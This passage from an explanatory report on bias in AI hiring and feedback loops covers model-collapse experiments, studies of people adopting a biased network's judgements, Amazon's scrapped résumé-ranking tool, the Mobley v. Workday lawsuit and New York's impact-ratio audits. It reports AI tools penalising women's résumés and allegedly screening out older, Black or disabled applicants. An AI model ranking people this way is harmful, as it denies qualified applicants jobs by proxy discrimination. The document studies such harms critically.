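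In the newest experiment of this kind, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had it write new biographies, trained it on those and repeated the process five times. In one version the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in another it imitated three complete examples. To measure bias, they compared how well the model recognised the professions of men and women from real biographies. For instance, it recognised nurses more easily if they were women. They also gave the model a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25%.

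| Training | Gender gap (continuing texts) | Knowledge test | Gender gap (imitating examples) | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Round 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| Round 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| Round 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| Round 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| Round 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of a deteriorating model appear. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while knowledge scores barely fell. In later rounds, the model clearly got worse at everything. In the version that imitated examples, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but this was not an improvement, because by then the model did no better than guessing on the knowledge test.

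The researchers also stress that the model became better at predicting text while its bias grew. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 when it continued texts. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated biographies had become more predictable. When each round started from a fresh copy of the model, the gap fluctuated between 14.2 and 18.3, which suggests that chance also accounts for some of the changes in the table.

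Each model in these simulations learns mostly or entirely from a single predecessor, which is harsher than ordinary practice. Training data from the web mixes the output of many models with human writing. The proportion of real data and any filtering by developers will affect how far these results carry over.

### Judgements that drift towards a biased model's

Human reviewers could interrupt these loops if they noticed a model's bias and corrected it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments, involving 1,401 people, on what happens when people work with a biased model.

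In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers said "more sad" 65% of the time. The network could do the task, since it reached 96% accuracy when trained on correct labels.

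The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers took correct labels and changed just enough of them to create a 3-point bias, the network's bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same 3-point bias, the network answered "more sad" every time, because the more common answer was always the best guess, as in the earlier example of features that reveal very little.

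Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, "more sad" rose to 56.3% of their first answers on average, and to 61.4% by the last of six blocks of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's, so the rise shows that their own judgement had shifted towards the network's bias and that they were not just deferring to it.

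When the partner was another person instead of a network, the bias did not grow significantly (50.6% before the task and 51.5% during it). People changed their answer in 11% of disagreements with a person and 33% of disagreements with the network. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot told some participants that the network was a person, and others that a person was a network. Bias grew in both groups, but less than when people knowingly worked with the network. The network's more extreme answers and people's readiness to trust it therefore both contributed to the growth in bias.

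The same mechanism can make people more accurate. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct answer reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. One that overstated the figure by 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points, and by more in a follow-up with longer exposure. The two algorithms had about equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more, and people who are unaware of a biased algorithm's influence have little reason to resist it.

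A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of its images of financial managers. One hundred participants chose which of six people, of different races and sexes, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and significantly more often afterwards. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such change. This fits the earlier finding that searching for pictures of occupations strengthened people's gender associations.

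None of these experiments completes the feedback loop by training a new model on the altered judgements. The first comes closest, because bias passed from one group of people to a network and from the network to another group. It also showed a sign that bias can fade. Before interacting with the network, new participants leaned slightly towards answering "more sad" in their first trials, but this bias disappeared with practice.

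### Reviewers with biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations, eight high-status and eight low-status. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth lacked qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers invented the AI recommendations so they could control which group the advice favoured and how strongly.

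Participants selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. This happened whether the recommendations matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them, so participants seem to have been following the recommendations rather than using them to justify preferences they already had.

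The 90% figure overstates the effect on candidates. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, so even the smallest possible preference counted as favouring a group. If everyone chose this way, a 90% rate would give the favoured men an interview 95% of the time and the others 55%. That is still a severe disparity, with an impact ratio of 0.58.

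The candidates were also about equally good, so following the advice never meant passing over a clearly better person. Reviewers might resist the advice more often if it did. The paper does not describe the participants as recruiters, although Wilson and colleagues found no sign that hiring experience changed how people responded to the advice.

Participants who took an implicit association test before screening résumés were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes about race and status. In some conditions, even people who thought the advice was poor followed it.

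Many employers rely on human review as a safeguard. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. If reviewers mostly follow the tool, their decisions are a poor check on it. They are also poor training data, because an employer that trained its next model on them would be recording the first model's preferences as human judgement.

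### One model, many employers

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this helps less if both employers use the same model. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 200 of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so probably nobody is shut out everywhere. If all five use the same model with the same cut-off, they reject the same 200 people. An audit of any single employer would find a 20% error rate in both cases.

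In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan show mathematically that sharing a model can also harm employers. The average quality of decisions can fall when every employer adopts the same model, even if it is more accurate than each employer's own judgement and nothing unexpected happens. When employers judge separately, one may recognise a good applicant whom another has missed.

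*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related model of a hiring market with shared advice, and concludes that the overall risk does not seem grave. The two results are compatible, because a loss can be real but small. The total is also a poor guide to how the loss is distributed. In the example, the five employers may fill all their vacancies with good people while the same 200 applicants get no offer.

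*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) calls this outcome homogenisation and measures it on standard fairness datasets. Models that shared training data reliably concentrated their rejections on the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups such as races, so a comparison of group averages could miss much of it. Building on the same large general-purpose model did not consistently homogenise outcomes, and the results depended on how developers had adapted it.

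These results come from theory and benchmarks, not from applicants' histories. The conditions for the problem do exist. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 report that 60 of the 100 largest American companies worked with one hiring-analytics firm, HireVue. But customers of the same firm may use different products, cut-offs or training data, so the figure does not show how often they reject the same people. Measuring that would require linking applications across employers.

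Sharing a model also makes the selective labels problem worse. If employers judge applicants separately, some applicants whom one employer underrates will find work elsewhere, and their success can reveal the error. If every employer relies on the same model, nobody hires the applicants it underrates, so there is no record of their work that could show the model was wrong.

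## What lawsuits, mandatory audits and company records reveal

The public learns about the ranking software that companies build or buy mainly from journalists' sources, court files and audits required by law. This evidence concerns real systems, but the people who supply it often have something at stake. A complaint contains allegations, and a judge's early rulings mostly decide whether the case can go on.

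### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

In 2014 Amazon started a project to automate its search for job candidates. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on the accounts of five anonymous people who knew the project. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. Its training data came from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

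By 2015 the company had realised that the tool rated men and women differently for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the models to be neutral towards the terms it had found, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The word-vector experiments had the same problem.

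People often explain the result by the shortage of women in the data. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. That is plausible for a tool that rewards resemblance, but a shortage of women alone would not bias every kind of model. Suppose 800 men and 200 women applied, and the company hired 10% of each. A model trained to predict which applicants were hired would not learn to penalise the word "women's" on a résumé, because applicants with that word were hired as often as anyone else. It would learn a penalty if the company had hired women at a lower rate. Dastin does not report what label Amazon used, so it is unclear how the bias arose in this case, the best-known example of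 biased training data.

The size of the effect is also unknown. Amazon never published the models, the data or the number of candidates whose scores changed. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

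Amazon's hiring project failed partly because of bias, but also because the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, with results close to random. Executives lost hope, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Engineers had noticed the bias about a year into the project, but the public learned of it three years later, and only because insiders talked to a reporter.

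### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law offers two main ways to challenge a biased hiring tool. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes a much larger share of one group than of another, whatever the employer intended. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. In age cases, the employer need only show that the practice is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

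A model without a group column usually raises the second issue. In the earlier hiring example, nobody designed the model to prefer group A, but it relied on university attendance, which produced a large gap that the employer could hardly defend as necessary for the business.

To make a disparate-impact claim, a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity. An investigator with the data and the model could do this for the hiring example by comparing selection rates and then running the model again without the university. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and may not know that software was involved.

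The two doctrines can also conflict when an employer tries to repair a model. Separate thresholds for each group can undo some kinds of bias (see the section on flawed labels), but since 1991 federal law has forbidden employers to use different thresholds on employment tests for people of different races or sexes. An employer that discovers biased ratings may therefore have to change the label or the features, even when adjusting the thresholds would be more accurate.

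### The claims against Workday

The most important test of these doctrines is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023 by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Workday sells recruiting software to employers, and Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. The judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), describes one application that he sent at 12:55 a.m. and that was rejected within an hour. His résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could infer his race, sex and approximate age even if the data had no column for them. That does not establish how Workday's software would react to such a cue, and in the résumé experiments some language models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges.

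A long run of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting product handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If someone sent 100 applications and each independently had this chance of success, the probability of receiving no offers would be only about 1 in 2,700. But if the jobs were popular and each application had a 2% chance, the probability would be 13%. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but it could come from an employer's own fixed rule, such as a required licence.

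Workday denies the allegations, saying in a statement that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Even if this is true, it does not rebut a disparate-impact claim, because a qualification can be a proxy for group membership. The company's other main argument is that its customers make the hiring decisions.

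In July 2024 Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. She also held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated part of their hiring to its software. At this stage a judge must treat the factual allegations as true, so Lin did not decide whether the software had rejected anyone.

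The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then let applicants aged 40 and over receive notice of the age claim and join it. According to the order, if the software only applied criteria that an employer had chosen, Workday might be no more liable than the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer used to sort applicants by age. An applicant belongs in the group only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, did not recommend hiring, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

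In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law, according to HR Dive. In June she allowed claims under California law because Workday had allegedly designed and run the tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she treated Workday as directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are also liable. She also kept a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

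On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age discrimination claim, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

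### What disclosure has and has not shown

The lawsuit has forced Workday to describe some of its products. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and from an application, compares them, and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it on or off. The plaintiffs also challenge two features that Workday acquired when it bought HiredScore in 2024. One measures how well an application fits a job, and the other suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says the two companies trained the features on different data, which would make a single explanation for every rejection less likely.

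A central dispute between the plaintiffs and Workday is whether its AI learns what a desirable applicant looks like from employers' existing staff, as the plaintiffs allege. That would make it similar to Amazon's tool as Goodman describes it. An outside test with matched résumés could show that a score changes with a name or a college, but not what data the model learned from or whether a recruiter ever looked at the score.

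Internal records could answer both questions. They could also help separate the software's effect from the employer's. Suppose an employer interviewed 10% of applicants under 40 and 9% of older ones before it switched on a feature, and 10% and 7% afterwards. The feature could not have caused the original gap, but it might have caused the increase if the applicants and the jobs had not changed. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to blaming every rejection on the software, but it does not show that the software is harmless, because people's accounts of their own rejections do not reveal whether the gap between older and younger applicants was wider at the 112 employers than at the others.

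The plaintiffs lack the data to measure that gap. According to Workday, the data obtained so far contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. In its 2025 order, the court had suggested using graduation years as a proxy, which would work for many applicants but underestimate the ages of people who studied late.

Other evidence may exist but remain secret. By June 2025 the plaintiffs suing Workday were seeking applicants' demographics, audit results and details of the algorithms, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its bias tests under attorney-client privilege. She reasoned that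 its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, since the company has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the outside parties the plaintiffs had asked for data had referred them to Workday. The plaintiffs won access to reports that Workday files with the government about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. These reports may show what the company knew about gaps among its own staff, but they are a poor substitute for data on how the tools scored people who applied to other employers.

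The ruling on privilege gives companies an incentive to keep their tests confidential. Maatman and colleagues advise employers to have lawyers direct the testing so that it stays privileged. This is defensible because a company that feared its results would become evidence might not test at all. But the public then has to accept that a product passed, without seeing which groups were compared, what measure was used or what the result was. The earlier argument that algorithms make discrimination easier to prove depends on an investigator having access to the data and the model, and after almost four years the plaintiffs still lack much of that access.

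### New York City's audits and the impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires publication. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test them every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is

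0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

This is below the four-fifths guideline, under which US agencies have since 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. The guideline is a rule of thumb. If a tool advances four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, and advancing one more woman would raise it to 1. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, a ratio of 0.85 can be far lower than chance would produce. A high ratio can also hide a large gap in rejections. When a tool advances 90% of women and 98% of men, the ratio is 0.92, but it rejects women five times as often.

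Combining employers can hide a gap completely.

| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio of the group advanced less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (women) |
| Employer 2 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 (men) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 (no gap) |

The city's rules allow several employers to rely on one audit of their pooled data, so gaps at different employers could cancel out in the results. Kline and colleagues found that gaps between men and women cancelled out similarly among human employers.

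Pooling can also create a gap that no employer has. Suppose 20 women and 80 men apply to one employer, which advances half of each group, while 80 women and 20 men apply to another, which advances a tenth of each. Each employer advances women and men at the same rate, but together they advance 18 of 100 women and 42 of 100 men, a selection-rate ratio of 0.43. An auditor needs the results for each employer, and preferably for each job, to recognise either case.

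The same problem arises in the Workday case, which involves hundreds of employers. Workday argued that its software's effects could vary between them. The court answered in its 2025 order that plaintiffs can prove the net effect of a common policy even if some parts of an organisation show no effect. That reasoning would help plaintiffs if most employers' results were skewed in the same direction, but it would not help the women at Employer 1, where the net effect is zero.

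For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can differ greatly from the share that gets an interview. If half of each of two equally large groups score above the median, the ratio between those shares is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% might choose 40 people from one group and 10 from the other. The audits also cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so they would not test the claim against Workday, which 15,000 people have joined.

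An impact ratio is also not adjusted for qualifications, so neither a low nor a high ratio proves whether a tool is fair. The health-care score, for instance, appeared to favour Black patients on this measure.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to follow the law's procedures. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with how the city enforced the law.

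Enforcement is difficult partly because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs do. If an employer has published no audit, an outsider cannot tell from its website whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or believes that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply. The experiments on biased hiring advice suggest that exempting tools whose scores are given less weight is risky, because people often followed recommendations they were free to ignore.

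### Legal duties that are moving in different directions

The US federal government now opposes the use of disparate impact, but the doctrine is still law. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using it. A federal memo in June 2026 went further and argued that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue, as the applicants in the Workday case are doing. But they have to pay for experts and fight for records that a federal agency could demand.

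Some states have added duties. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 explicitly apply the state's discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but in 2025 it postponed the start to June 2026 so legislators could revise the law.

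The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software for recruiting and screening job candidates as high-risk. It requires developers to examine their training data for possible bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. It also allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity in order to detect and correct bias, which addresses one of the problems with withholding such data described earlier. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

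Opponents of disparate-impact liability, including the Trump administration, argue that it pushes employers to balance their hiring by race to avoid lawsuits, even if they have never discriminated. An employer that fears a low impact ratio could adjust its choices until the ratio looks acceptable, without checking whether the tool measures skill. Audits also cost money, and a rule that discourages screening software may leave decisions to recruiters who are no fairer, as Pisanelli's field study suggests.

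Supporters can reply that the law already lets an employer keep a practice that is necessary for the job, whatever its impact ratio. The duty to justify a gap is most useful when a model has learned from biased labels, because the gap may be unintended. But an impact ratio alone cannot show whether the labels were biased.

Both sides might find it easier to accept a requirement to keep better records than a required ratio. If employers had to store each applicant's score, the decision and, for those hired, later performance, an investigator could check whether the score predicts good work equally well for each group. The problem of selective labels would remain, because rejected applicants would have no performance records. Employers would also have to collect applicants' age, race and sex and keep that information from the people and software making the decisions.
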